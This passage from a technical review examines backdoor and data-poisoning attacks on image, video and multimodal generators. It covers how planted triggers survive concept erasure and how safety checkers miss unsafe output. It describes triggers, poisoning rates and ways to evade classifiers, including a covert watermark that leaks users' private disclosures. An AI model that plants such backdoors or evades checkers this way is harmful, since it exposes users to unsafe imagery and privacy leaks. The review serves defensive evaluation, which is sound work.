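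Huang, Chang and their co-authors had reported almost no damage from RECELER, with an FID of 14.10 on everyday captions compared with 14.27 for the original model. Both findings can be right, because everyday captions rarely name celebrities and the harm falls on concepts close to the erased one. The harm also grows with the number of erasures. After the team erased five celebrities from a clean model, the classifier recognised other celebrities in only 34% of images with AdvUnlearn, 20% with RECE and 16% with RECELER. With UCE and MACE, it still recognised them in about 90%.

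A cautious developer might limit such damage by stopping the erasure as soon as the celebrity's name no longer works. The backdoor would then succeed more often than the table shows. With RECELER, for example, the trigger still succeeded about half the time at a point when the name had already stopped working.

The attack worked on Stable Diffusion 2.1 as well as 1.4. On 2.1, the deepest celebrity backdoor succeeded between 71% and 91% of the time after erasure with UCE, ESD or RECE. The team couldn't get the other three erasure methods to work on that version.

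### A first test on FLUX

Grebe and colleagues repeated the nudity test on FLUX with ESD and UCE, the two erasure methods easiest to adapt. The average count was 260 after erasure alone and 731.5 when the deepest attack preceded erasure. The text-encoder attack barely changed the average (269.5), and the cross-attention attack raised it to 365.5.

The team calls this study preliminary, and its results also call for caution because neither erasure method removes much from FLUX, even without a backdoor. In *GEM*, Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026) found that on clean FLUX models, the share of the same 931 prompts that produced nudity fell only from 20.2% to 17.6% with ESD and 18.7% with UCE. The preliminary study is therefore good evidence that the backdoor works on FLUX, but weak evidence that it would survive a thorough erasure. Two newer methods, EraseFlow and GEM, reduced the share to 9.8%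 and 6.8%, but GEM's designers have not yet tested it against these backdoors.

### Who would plant one, and who would erase it

Someone who wants explicit pictures doesn't need this attack, because the original Stable Diffusion is free to download. The backdoor is useful only where users can't change the weights, such as on a website that runs the model for them. The attacker would have to publish a checkpoint good enough for such a site to adopt, and the site would have to erase the concept without noticing that a trigger was linked to it. Users who want explicit pictures would then have to learn the trigger.

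According to its code repository, Civitai already uses concept erasure to moderate its on-site generator. It trains small erasure adapters, called SPMs, on several concepts and merges them. When Civitai announced the technology in 2024, it described removing the concept of children from widely used open models so that they can't produce abuse imagery, but it gave no measurements.

SPMs weren't among the six methods in the backdoor study, and they may be more vulnerable. An SPM trained on one model also works on related models without further training. A site could therefore load a ready-made SPM onto a poisoned checkpoint that wasn't used in its training, whereas every method in the study ran on the poisoned model itself. Civitai also relies on automatic detection and human moderators, who could catch an image that the erasure missed.

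The study didn't test a backdoor triggered by an everyday phrase. That would be a different attack, aimed at users who don't want explicit images. The site's owners might trust a model with such a backdoor more because they had erased nudity from it.

Defenders can use the same experiment to test an erasure method by planting their own trigger, erasing the concept, and checking whether the trigger still works. If it does, the method has blocked the obvious request but left the model able to draw the concept. This is a main use of the work, according to the conference's summary of *Erased but Not Forgotten*.

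The results of such a check depend heavily on the choice of backdoor. RECE and RECELER would have looked nearly perfect on celebrities if they had been tested with only the text-encoder attack. Testers also need to confirm that the trigger works before they erase anything. When the team planted five celebrity triggers in one model, one never worked and another worked only 14% of the time, so a low score for either trigger after erasure would have been little evidence that erasure had removed it.

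## Repeating the attacks on transformer, flow-matching and video generators

Most experiments on poisoned generators used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 2.1. Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX replace the U-Net denoiser with a transformer, are trained with flow matching, and use more than one text encoder. Each of these changes could help or hinder an attacker.

### Velocity and joint attention

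Older models predict the noise in a picture. FLUX uses rectified flow, a form of flow matching, which *Flux-Guard* (2026) describes as a straight path between noise and real images. Training mixes a clean grid z₀ with noise ε

zₜ = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · ε

and teaches the network to output the velocity, ε − z₀, which points from the picture towards the noise. To generate a picture, the program starts from noise and moves the opposite way, usually in fewer steps than older models need.

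This should make little difference to poisoning. The loss is still a squared error, so a hateful cartoon labelled as a cat shifts the prediction as it did before. The noise also follows directly from the velocity v:

ε = zₜ + (1 − t) · v

Attacks and erasure methods that compare noise predictions, such as ESD, therefore need only a change of formula.

The new attention layers matter more. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, every cross-attention layer receives the same text vectors from the encoder, and EvilEdit relies on this to calculate an exact edit for one vector. FLUX has no separate cross-attention (*Erased Rectified Flow Transformers Still Remain Unsafe Under Concept Attack*, 2025). It joins text and image features into one sequence before attention, so the text vectors change from layer to layer and come to depend on the unfinished image. An edit calculated for a fixed vector therefore fits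 the first layer at best. This should hinder both EvilEdit and UCE, the erasure method that uses nearly the same calculation.

The nudity tests by Grebe and colleagues fit this expectation. After erasure with ESD or UCE, the cross-attention backdoor increased the number of exposed body parts about two thirds as much as the deepest attack did on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but less than a quarter as much on FLUX. Without a backdoor, UCE left 245 exposed body parts on FLUX and 83 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, while ESD's counts were closer, at 275 and 197. The two generators differ in many other ways, so this is only modest support.

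### How many text encoders must an attacker change?

Stable Diffusion 1.5 has one text encoder, SDXL and FLUX have two, and Stable Diffusion 3 has three: CLIP-L, CLIP-G and T5-XXL, a much larger language model. If an attacker alters one of Stable Diffusion 3's encoders, the other two still pass on the original prompt. *Tuning Just Enough* (Chen, Jeong and colleagues, March 2026) measured how much protection this gives.

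They applied Struppek and colleagues' attack to each of Stable Diffusion 3's encoders separately, then tried all seven combinations of altered and original encoders. The trigger was a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "o". They also tested MELT, a less resource-intensive version that trains small LoRA adapters for the encoders and leaves their original weights unchanged.

| What the attack changes | Example | Smallest set that suffices | Success, retraining that set | Success, MELT | Share of encoder parameters MELT trains |
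|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole prompt | Any request gives a white teapot | All three | 97.8% | 99% | 0.20% |
| One object | A dog becomes a cup | CLIP-G | 100% | 99% | 0.11% |
| The style | The picture becomes a pencil sketch | Both CLIP encoders | 99.6% | 100% | 0.14% |
| An action | Pointing at an animal becomes holding it | Both CLIP encoders | 76% | 77% | 0.14% |

Altering only the two CLIP encoders was enough to replace the whole prompt in 70% of attempts. T5-XXL holds about 85% of the encoder parameters, so retraining it would take a lot of computation, most of which MELT avoids. FID stayed within 0.6 points of the original model's 24.46. Even with all three encoders altered, attempts to change an action succeeded only about three quarters of the time, perhaps because the denoiser also influences how people and objects interact.

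The object result is surprising, since two untouched encoders were still processing a prompt about a dog. The trigger may have helped the attack because it replaced the "o" in "dog", and the untouched encoders may not have recognised the misspelled word. They might counteract the attack more if the trigger were an ordinary, correctly spelled word, which is the case that matters for users with benign prompts.

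None of the 17 targets was unsafe imagery. The closest was "a soldier fighting in war", and the others included bananas, sunglasses and pixel art. A backdoor that adds nudity to the requested scene most resembles a change of style, so altering the two CLIP encoders might be enough, but the study did not test this. Briglia and colleagues produced nudity and violence on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX by altering the code of both the CLIP and T5 encoders, so their result does not show whether one would have been enough. The smallest set of encoders that must be altered probably also varies between generators. Chen, Jeong and colleagues cite an earlier attack, TWIST, that turned dogs into cats on FLUX by altering a single encoder.

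Their comparison with older attacks shows that success rates can drop sharply from one model to another. EvilEdit replaced the object 100% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but 46% on SDXL, and Huang and colleagues' personalisation attack fell from 92% to 6%. The two encoder attacks stayed at 98% or above on both models. Joint attention can't explain the drop, because SDXL still uses cross-attention. Editing SDXL's key and value matrices can also work, since the attack triggered by a cat chasing a butterfly changed those matrices and succeeded more than 99% of the time. EvilEdit may just need more adjustment for the larger model.

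### Offensive content spread over a video

A prompt for a video leaves most of the background and movement unspecified, and an attacker can use that freedom. In *BadVideo*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two text-to-video models on 1,000 clips, 200 of them poisoned. When the prompt contained the trigger, the models usually still showed the requested scene, but with one of three additions: the two halves of a swear word appearing at different moments, a political billboard in the background that gradually turned into an insult, or an increasingly unsettling look.

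A filter that checks one frame at a time may find nothing wrong, because the viewer has to join the halves of the word or notice the change between frames. The team notes that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, checked one frame per second.

One of the models, LaVie, adapts the convolutional design of older image generators to video. The other, Open-Sora 1.2, is a transformer that the team sampled with rectified flow. The team used a multimodal language model to check every frame of each video for the planted content, and volunteers watched a random sample of 100 videos.

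| Planted content | LaVie, software | LaVie, volunteers | Open-Sora, software | Open-Sora, volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split swear word | 84.3% | 92.3% | 80.5% | 79.5% |
| Changing billboard | 86.5% | 91.6% | 81.6% | 83.3% |
| Unsettling look | 88.2% | 90.2% | 96.4% | 93.5% |

The newer design evidently didn't prevent the attack, but the triggered videos lost the requested scene more often. On Open-Sora, 71% to 75% of them still showed what the prompt asked for, compared with 89.6% after clean fine-tuning. On LaVie, the drop was at most six percentage points. The attack's success rate stayed above 80% for every kind of planted content after further fine-tuning on clean clips.

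To test a stronger filter, the team told GPT-4o that harmful content might unfold over time. It caught 2% of the poisoned videos from a single frame and 52% from 16 frames. Without the hint, it caught 12%. Two dedicated moderation models caught none, but a swear word or a gloomy atmosphere may not break their rules, so this result is weak evidence of how they would handle nudity or gore. These models are also old now, and current ones might do considerably better.

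Another check looked for anything in the frames that the prompt hadn't mentioned. It flagged 18% of the poisoned videos and 22% of the clean ones, which is no better than guessing, because ordinary videos also contain many details that their prompts don't mention.

The unsettling scenes count as disturbing, and the insults are at least offensive. The team mentions pornography and violence as possible uses but did not measure either.

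### A backdoor triggered by movement

Interactive video models generate a scene while the user steers through it, as in a game. In *BadAction* (September 2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues attacked one such model, Astra, which is built on the flow-matching transformer Wan2.1. Their trigger was a fixed sequence of four camera movements, after which the video froze and stopped responding to the user's controls.

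The attack succeeded 91.0% of the time by an automatic measure of change between frames, and 89.6% of the time as judged by ten volunteers. A word in the text prompt worked as a trigger only 29.7% of the time. Poisoning also worsened video quality when no trigger was present. Fréchet Video Distance, the video counterpart of FID, rose from 345.7 for the clean model to 759.1 for the poisoned one. The paper says the attack preserves normal video quality, but it bases this on a comparison with other poisoned models, most of which did as badly or worse.

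A frozen picture is a nuisance and could be dangerous in a driving simulator, but it isn't explicit or disturbing imagery. It is also easy to produce, because the model only has to repeat what is already on the screen. To show explicit imagery, the model would have to introduce new content and keep it consistent as the user moved around.

### Generators that write pictures token by token

Some generators have no denoiser at all. An autoregressive generator represents a picture as a long sequence of tokens from a fixed set and predicts them one after another, much as a language model predicts words:

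p(picture | prompt) = ∏ p(xᵢ | prompt, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Poisoning should work here for the same reason as before, since training on a mislabelled picture makes the picture's tokens more likely whenever that caption appears. *Token by Token, Compromised* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, May 2026) confirmed this with an attack called ToBAC, which it describes as the first backdoor in this kind of image generator.

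Researchers poisoned 100 of 10,000 training pairs so that ordinary adjectives and nouns triggered a logo, a flag or an anarchy symbol in the picture. On two models, Liquid and Janus-Pro, the attack succeeded between 34% and 86% of the time, depending on the model and the symbol. Without the trigger, the symbol appeared in at most 2% of pictures. Human raters were sometimes stricter than the software used to score the attack. For the combination that scored 86%, they clearly recognised the symbol in 67% of pictures.

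In a variant where the attacker controls training, the trigger need not be related to the target. Smoking scenes with text promoting smoking appeared 66.8% of the time when the trigger was "tobacco" and 66.2% when it was "pillow". An attacker could therefore pick almost any everyday word, though a common one would expose the backdoor sooner.

The same network also writes text. Once it has drawn the planted symbol, the picture becomes part of its context and can trigger a second backdoor that makes it write a message endorsing the symbol. On Janus-Pro, the planted picture and message appeared together up to 90.3% of the time. Tying the message directly to the trigger word instead gave a rate of only 22.7% for the same symbol.

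In one case, training on the same pairs in both directions, text to picture and picture to text, cut the attack's joint success rate on Liquid from 57.2% to 2.4%. The researchers caution that this breaks the link between picture and message but doesn't remove a backdoor that affects only pictures. It therefore offers little defence against unsafe imagery.

They did plant nudity and gore in Liquid and in a third model, Emu3, but give only sample pictures and no success rates. Emu3 was generally harder to attack than Liquid, with success rates of 4% to 53% for harmless targets.

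Other multimodal systems combine a language model with flow-matching image generation. In October, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisoned Conversation*, planted backdoors in two of them, BAGEL and OmniGen2. The trigger was something personal the user had mentioned earlier in the chat, such as being pregnant or having depression. The model then added an invisible watermark to a later, unrelated picture, so that anyone with the right decoder could learn what the user had said. Across 13 such disclosures, phrased in ways absent from training, the decoder's detection rate averaged 70.0%, with false alarms on 1% of the other pictures.

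The study shows that a trigger can appear several messages before a request for a picture of a cat, where a test of single prompts would never find it. The resulting pictures looked normal, so the study provides no direct evidence about unsafe content, but an attacker might use the same method to show offensive pictures only to users who had mentioned their religion. That would probably be harder than adding a faint mark, and the team didn't try it.

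All the token-based and multimodal systems in these tests are open models. None of the experiments covers the closed generators inside commercial assistants, whose weights outsiders can't change.

### Which attacks work where

None of these studies tried Wu and colleagues' experiment, which used hateful memes captioned as cats, on Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX. The closest is the captioning attack that made FLUX draw sunflowers when asked for a cow. Among the attacks on newer image generators, only Briglia and colleagues' has a measured rate of unsafe images from everyday captions.

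In the table, "unsafe" means that at least one study demonstrated the attack with unsafe content, whether or not the prompt was benign. "Harmless only" means that the successful tests used only inoffensive targets.

| Attack | Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 2.1, SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, FLUX | Video | Token-based and multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Unsafe: hateful memes | Harmless only: sunflowers for cows | Unsafe: disturbing scenes | Harmless only: logos and symbols |
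| Altered text encoder | Unsafe: nudity | Harmless only: MELT | Untested | Untested |
| Edited attention matrices | Unsafe: nudity | Unsafe: nudity, with a weaker effect | Untested | Untested |
| Main network retrained with an altered loss | Unsafe: nudity | Unsafe: nudity | Harmless only: frozen frames | Unsafe: nudity and gore, sample pictures only |
| Adapter for others to load | Unsafe: nudity and gore | Harmless only: tests of 20 images | Untested | Untested |
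| Altered program code | Unsafe: nudity and violence | Unsafe: nudity and violence | Untested | Untested |

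## Mathematical accounts of why small changes have large effects

Wu and colleagues found that twenty mislabelled memes can corrupt a model's output for a prompt. Fine-tuning on harmless pictures can also bring back content that a developer has erased from a model. Researchers have offered mathematical explanations for both effects, but these simplify heavily, and each leaves some experimental results unexplained.

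### Concept sparsity

Shan and colleagues counted how often particular words appear in the captions of a web dataset with 600 million pictures. "Dog" appears in about 0.1% of them and "fantasy" in about 0.04%. They call this scarcity concept sparsity. Since poison competes only with pictures of the same concept, the number of poisoned pictures needed is roughly

m = r · f · N

where N is the size of the dataset, f is the concept's share of it, and r is the ratio of poisoned to clean pictures that corrupts the concept. With their estimate of 2% for r, the numbers are:

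| | Dog | Fantasy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 600,000 | 240,000 |
| Poisoned pictures needed | 12,000 | 4,800 |
| Share of the whole dataset | 0.002% | 0.0008% |

If the attack needed 20% of the whole dataset, it would take 120 million pictures. 12,000 is far fewer, but still far more than Nightshade's 100 or so, which came from much smaller training runs. In the run on a million pictures, the average concept had about 2,260 clean pictures, 2% of which is about 45.

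The account assumes that captions divide into separate concepts and that a model learns each concept mainly from its own pictures, so the poison needed should grow in proportion to the number of clean pictures. Shan and colleagues found a linear increase, though the figure of 12,000 comes from extrapolating far beyond the range they tested. The assumption of separate concepts is only roughly true, because poisoning one concept also damages related ones. Pictures captioned "puppy" presumably help protect "dog", so the real number may be higher.

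Sparsity doesn't explain why a ratio of 2% is enough. Since a denoiser learns an average, one poisoned picture among 50 clean ones should barely matter. Crude mislabelling fits this expectation better, since it took at least 500 pairs, or about 18% of all the pairs for a concept with 2,260 clean pictures. That is close to the 20% that attacks on other kinds of model needed, although the 20% is a share of the whole dataset and the 18% is a share of one concept. The rest of Nightshade's advantage must come from how it alters the images.

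The formula also fits poorly with models that have already finished training. The released models that Shan and colleagues attacked had seen about 986,000 clean pictures per concept, so a 2% poisoning rate would require nearly 20,000 poisoned pairs. But 750 to 1,000 crudely mislabelled pairs were enough when the team mixed them into 100,000 new ones. If concepts were as common in the new data as in the million-picture run, each would have had only about 226 clean pictures, and the poison would have outnumbered them by more than three to one. The balance between poisoned and clean pictures in the latest round of training therefore seems to matter most. Wu and colleagues' basic attack is the extreme case, because that round included no clean pictures of cats.

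### A linear model of resurgence

To study why erased concepts return, Suriyakumar and colleagues replaced the denoiser with a single matrix W that guesses the noise ε in a noisy picture x. As in ordinary training, x is √a times the clean picture plus √(1 − a) times the noise, and the loss is

L = E ‖Wx − ε‖²

Certain directions in the space of pictures represent the erased concept. The team assumes perfect erasure, meaning that W's output has no component in those directions, and asks what happens when fine-tuning starts on other pictures.

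The answer depends on the gradient, which tells the training program how to change the weights. Let γ measure how far the fine-tuning gradients overlap with the erased directions, and let λ be the largest variance of the new pictures along those directions. The result is a pair of lower bounds:

gradient in the erased directions ≥ 2√(1 − a) · √γ

weight change in the erased directions ≥ √(1 − a) · √γ / (aλ + 1 − a)

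The paper states the second bound with an extra factor of 2, which cancels in the proof. The denominator reflects the curvature of the loss. When λ is small, the loss is flat, so the weights have to move further to reach its lowest point.

In two dimensions, a picture is just two numbers, and the first can stand for the erased concept. Suppose that the fine-tuning gradients lie along a single line. Then √γ is the cosine of the angle between this line and the erased direction, which is 0.5 at 60 degrees and 0.1 at about 84 degrees. (The paper defines γ as a smallest eigenvalue, which has to be taken only over the gradients' own directions, or it would always be zero here.) With a = 0.9, the bounds are:

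| Overlap √γ | Variance λ | Gradient, at least | Weight change, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.316 | 0.158 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.316 | 0.832 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.063 | 0.032 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.166 |

Both bounds shrink in proportion to the overlap. Cutting the variance to a tenth raises the bound on the weight change about fivefold, so a flat loss can make up for a small overlap. The proof assumes a single training step of ideal length, and a shorter step would change the weights less.

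However, the exact gradient in this example is 0.632 in every row, whatever the overlap. Training adds noise in all directions, so a model that predicts no noise in the erased direction makes an error there, and fine-tuning on any pictures will start to correct it. This agrees with the finding that pictures of a dog can bring back nudity. But overlap affects only the proof's guarantee, so this mathematical model doesn't show that fine-tuning on more closely related pictures brings back more.

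It is also doubtful that a change in these weights means the concept has returned. A generator subtracts the noise it predicts, so if it predicts none in the erased direction, it removes nothing there. After fine-tuning with λ = 0.1, and assuming that the two numbers are uncorrelated, the best W removes just over half of whatever lies in that direction. With λ = 0 it would remove everything. In this simplified model, then, a larger weight change leaves less of the erased content in the picture. The proof shows that fine-tuning disturbs the erased weights, but not that erased pictures come back.

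The experiments give the theory mixed support. It predicts some resurgence whenever there is any overlap, and most of the seven erasure methods showed a lot. But the theory has no term for the choice of method, which made a large difference. Celebrities erased with ESD returned almost completely, while those erased with UCE hardly returned. UCE's test was arguably harder, since the team retrained every weight after finding no resurgence with LoRA. The linear model has no prompts, so it can't represent UCE's redirection of names.

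Erasing more concepts adds more erased directions, which increases the total gradient along them in the linear model. Resurgence increased with the number of erased concepts for ESD, but not noticeably for the other six methods. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, celebrities erased with ESD went from 29% to 93% of images, while Iron Man did not return. A smaller overlap could explain the difference, but Suriyakumar and colleagues didn't measure overlap or curvature in a real generator, and they acknowledge that their analysis may not extend to nonlinear models.

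### Many poisoned concepts at once

In *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Ding and colleagues try to explain why poisoning one concept usually makes a model generate coherent images of the wrong thing, while poisoning hundreds can make it implode.

They picture the text vectors and the image vectors as two networks of points, with stronger links between more similar points. Training has to match one network to the other. For N training pairs, each with an image vector xᵢ and a caption vector yᵢ, they define the alignment difficulty as

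AD = (α/N) · Σ D(xᵢ, yᵢ) + ((1 − α)/N²) · Σ |D(xᵢ, xₖ) − D(yᵢ, yₖ)|

where D is a distance between 0 and 1. The first term is large when pictures don't fit their captions, and the second when similar pictures have dissimilar captions or the reverse. The team set α to 0.8 and calculated the distances from CLIP vectors.

With 200 poisoned pairs among 20,000, the first term can rise by at most 0.8 × 1%, or 0.008, and the second hardly changes. The matching is then about as easy as before, so the model learns a false pair as easily as a true one. When Ding and colleagues poisoned "bird" with images of chandeliers, the cross-attention map for "bird" showed the outline of a chandelier. The word still controlled a definite region of the picture, but that region contained the wrong object.

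Poisoning 500 concepts with 40 pairs each raised the difficulty from 0.441 to 0.592. Ding and colleagues conjecture that beyond some level the model can no longer satisfy all the conflicting pairs, so it averages them into something meaningless. The maps fit this conjecture. The map for the unpoisoned concept "seashell" became scattered noise. In prompts with two objects, the maps for both words looked nearly the same, so the model could no longer match each word to its part of the picture.

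This account is only partly proven. The theorem assumes that different concepts are completely separate, and it shows that for some arrangement of the poison, difficulty rises with the number of poisoned concepts. The claim that high difficulty leads to implosion is a conjecture, and the theory gives no threshold.

To test it, the team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 pairs. The poisoned data was either crudely mislabelled or disguised using Nightshade's method. An image counted as matching its prompt if its CLIP score exceeded 0.236, as about 90% of the original model's images do.

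| Poisoned concepts | Kind of poison | Difficulty | Images matching the prompt, unpoisoned concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.441 | 90% |
| 100 | Mislabelled | 0.470 | 65.6% |
| 250 | Mislabelled | 0.515 | 43.5% |
| 500 | Mislabelled | 0.592 | 34.0% |
| 100 | Disguised | 0.446 | 71.7% |
| 250 | Disguised | 0.453 | 62.5% |
| 500 | Disguised | 0.465 | 54.8% |

Within each kind of poison, results worsen as difficulty increases, as the theory predicts. The decline is gradual, though, and the largest drop comes with the first 100 concepts, so "implosion" suggests a more sudden collapse than the figures show. Poisoned concepts did about as badly as the others (37.4% with 500 mislabelled concepts). Sparsity alone would not predict this, because that account treats each concept separately.

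The difficulty score doesn't work well for comparing the two kinds of poison. Disguised poison in 500 concepts scored lower than mislabelled poison in 100, but did more damage. This is probably because the disguise changes what the generator's own image encoder detects, while the score relies on CLIP, which still matches the picture to its caption.

The score also doesn't account for differences between generators. With 500 mislabelled concepts, the difficulty was the same for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 1.5, but 71.5% of version 2.1's images matched the prompt, compared with 35.7% of version 1.5's. Only 11.6% of version 2.1's images both matched the prompt and passed a test of visual quality, compared with 35.6% of version 1.5's, because many of version 2.1's images were blocks of a single colour. Ding and colleagues suspect that version 2.1's image decoder handles meaningless input poorly,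 a factor their theory doesn't cover.

A more basic weakness is that the poisoned share of the data grew with the number of concepts, from 8% to 40%. The experiments therefore can't show whether the variety of false pairs matters more than their total number. Spreading the same 4,000 poisoned pairs over 10, 100 and 500 concepts would help separate the two effects.

The same problem affects a further test on ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes. The match rate for unpoisoned classes fell from 73.5% to 19.0% when the team poisoned 100 classes, but by then every fine-tuning picture had a false caption. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the model did not implode. With eight classes poisoned, 87.4% of the images for the other two were still correct, although the difficulty had nearly tripled. The team suggests that ten simple categories are easy enough to learn even with many false pairs.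 That is plausible, but it means a rise in difficulty predicts little unless we know the dataset.

Spillover from a single poisoned concept doesn't fit the theory either. Ding and colleagues expect one lightly poisoned concept to leave the others unaffected, but Wu and colleagues' attack on "cat" also changed the images of dogs. Ding and colleagues' theorem treats "cat" and "dog" as no more alike than "cat" and "truck", so it can't account for damage that depends on similarity. The cat attack was also much heavier than the light poisoning they had in mind.

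Recovery from implosion is slow. Fine-tuning an imploded model on 30,000 clean pairs raised its match rate from 56.6% to 73.3%, with most of the gain in the first 10,000. The team recommends going back to an earlier copy of the model instead. Their formula doesn't apply here because it assumes that fine-tuning starts from a clean model.

Implosion limits how many prompts an attacker can usefully corrupt, but the limit may depend on the method. Struppek and colleagues put 32 backdoors in one text encoder without making normal pictures worse. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) attributes implosion to poisoned concepts whose cross-attention covers the same parts of the picture, and tries to plant many backdoors while preventing that overlap. If this explanation is right, the number of poisoned concepts matters less than how much they interfere with one another.

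## Tests of safety checkers on the images poisoned models produce

A safety checker inspects the finished image and ignores the prompt, so it works the same way whether the user typed a benign prompt, a secret trigger or an explicit request. If a poisoned model turned "a photo of a cat" into a hateful meme, a prompt filter would find nothing wrong, but a safety checker could still block the image. It could do so even if nobody knew the model was poisoned, as long as it was running and could recognise that kind of image.

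### Scoring an attack is not the same as stopping it

Wang, Zhu and colleagues, who poisoned video generators, appear to be the only team that has tested moderation tools as a defence on a poisoned generator's output. No team seems to have run such a test on still images.

Wu and colleagues advise services to compare each finished image with known hateful memes, train classifiers on those memes, and update both as new memes appear. They write that these steps can effectively reduce the risk, but they didn't test a checker on images from their own poisoned models. Their similarity score makes the same kind of comparison as the first step, so that step would probably work for any meme already on the service's list.

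Other teams ran image classifiers on poisoned output only to count successful attacks. Lyu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Briglia and colleagues used InstructBLIP. Their high attack success rates are mildly encouraging, because a service that checked every image with the same model and prompt would have blocked every image these studies counted as a success.

The argument is circular, though, because nobody labelled the remaining pictures independently. Those that Gemini didn't put in the intended category could be harmless, or unsafe but misclassified. A proper test would need human labels for all the pictures.

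Most of the evidence on safety checkers comes from images that poisoned models didn't produce, taken either from the web or from ordinary generators. This evidence probably applies fairly well to nudity, since a poisoned Stable Diffusion draws naked people much as the original does. It may apply less well to images such as a cat partly transformed into a meme, which are less like those tested.

### What Stable Diffusion's checker can recognise

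The developers of Stable Diffusion published the 17 vectors that its checker compares with each picture, but not the words they represent. They told Rando and colleagues that they wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit content.

The team recovered the words anyway by computing vectors for a long list of candidates and looking for matches. Fifteen matched exactly and the other two almost exactly, so the team could establish that all seventeen words are sexual. In the team's tests, the checker blocked no violence or gore, so it would not stop the violent version of Briglia and colleagues' backdoor.

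Three further vectors represent children. If an image comes close to one of them, the checker lowers the thresholds for the other 17, which makes it stricter about nudity but adds no protection against violence.

Even the nude pictures from that backdoor might sometimes pass the safety checker, because they keep most of the requested scene, and harmless scenery can prevent the checker from detecting nudity.

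The checker also blocks harmless pictures. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced his name with "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz", "a man" or "a woman". The sample is small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. CLIP apparently places pictures of Trump near one of the checker's stored concepts.

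In *Unsafe Diffusion*, Qu and colleagues tested the checker on generated pictures that were either safe or in one of five unsafe categories. It caught 52% of the unsafe pictures, and 59% of the pictures it flagged were unsafe. Its accuracy was 75%, but flagging nothing would have been nearly as accurate because most of the pictures were safe. It missed some of the unsafe pictures because the set included violent, hateful and political ones, which it isn't designed to flag.

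### Hateful memes

Wu and colleagues report that Pepe the Frog passes Stable Diffusion's checker, which is unsurprising given the checker's list of concepts. The result for the classifier from *Unsafe Diffusion* is more worrying, because it was trained to recognise hateful images as well as four other categories. It was about 90% accurate on unsafe and safe images in general, but Wu and colleagues report an accuracy of 44.19% on hateful memes. If every picture in that test was hateful, the classifier missed more than half.

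Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) found the same weakness in other classifiers in a larger study, *UnsafeBench*. They searched LAION-5B and Lexica for unsafe keywords and hand-labelled 10,146 of the results, about half from the web and half from image generators. The labels are somewhat subjective, as agreement among the three annotators was only moderate (0.47, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

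The team scored eight classifiers by F1, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall R (the share of unsafe images caught):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The detector Q16 had the best F1 score on hateful images, at 0.533. OpenAI's GPT-4V, a general model that answers questions about pictures, scored 0.423, and the *Unsafe Diffusion* classifier scored 0.292.

Of the two leading classifiers, Q16 missed 31% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 17% of the harmless ones, while GPT-4V missed 14% and wrongly flagged 43%. These rates imply that about one image in six was hateful, so more than half of the images Q16 flagged and over 70% of those GPT-4V flagged were harmless. Both classifiers missed the same 58 hateful images, including the Happy Merchant, one of the memes that Wu and colleagues planted.

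### Photographs and generated pictures

Developers trained several common classifiers on web images, which differ from generated images. The table gives F1 scores for sexual images in *UnsafeBench*.

| Classifier | Web images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| LAION's NSFW detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |
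| *Unsafe Diffusion* classifier | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA, an open model similar to GPT-4V | 0.674 | 0.866 |

The *Unsafe Diffusion* classifier probably did better on generated images because it was trained only on them. F1 also depends on the share of images that are unsafe, so small differences between the columns mean little. But the generated half of the benchmark had a higher share of unsafe images overall (44%, compared with 36%), which would tend to raise its scores, so this difference alone is unlikely to explain the first four declines.

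Safety checkers seem to have trouble with two features of generated pictures, artistic styles and grids of several small pictures. To test this, the team gave realistic unsafe images an oil-painting style or rearranged them into grids. NudeNet, Q16 and LAION's detector generally made more mistakes as the style grew stronger or the grid larger. The test used only 17 original images, but it is directly relevant to poisoned models because Lyu and colleagues' adapters imitate artistic styles and Wu and colleagues' memes are cartoons.

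*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three checkers with human labels on 400 generated images. Stable Diffusion's checker agreed with the humans 59.0% of the time, the *Unsafe Diffusion* classifier 73.5%, and OpenAI's Moderation API 89.2%. The *Unsafe Diffusion* classifier had reached 90% accuracy on its makers' own images. A checker's accuracy on one set of images is evidently a poor guide to its accuracy on another, so these figures may not apply to poisoned models.

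Training safety checkers on generated images helps. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on most of *UnsafeBench*, and it scored 0.844 on the rest, compared with 0.717 for GPT-4V. On 800 generated images from another collection, the scores fell to 0.675 for the fine-tuned LLaVA and 0.577 for GPT-4V.

An attacker who knows which checker a service uses could be harder to defend against. The team made tiny changes to images, designed to mislead a particular classifier. With one method, Stable Diffusion's checker misclassified every image it had previously classified correctly, while LLaVA still got 59% to 71% right. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. A poisoned generator that added such changes to its own images might evade a known checker, but the team altered finished images and did not test whether a generator could learn to do this.

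### Newer image guards

Several companies and research groups now offer guards built on vision-language models, which take a picture and a written policy and answer in words. *SingGuard* (2026) compared many of them using only the picture, with no prompt or caption. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Guard | *UnsafeBench* | Pornography | Hateful memes | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 (Google) | 0.532 | 0.727 | 0.821 | 0.739 |
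| LlavaGuard | 0.578 | 0.873 | 0.659 | 0.991 |
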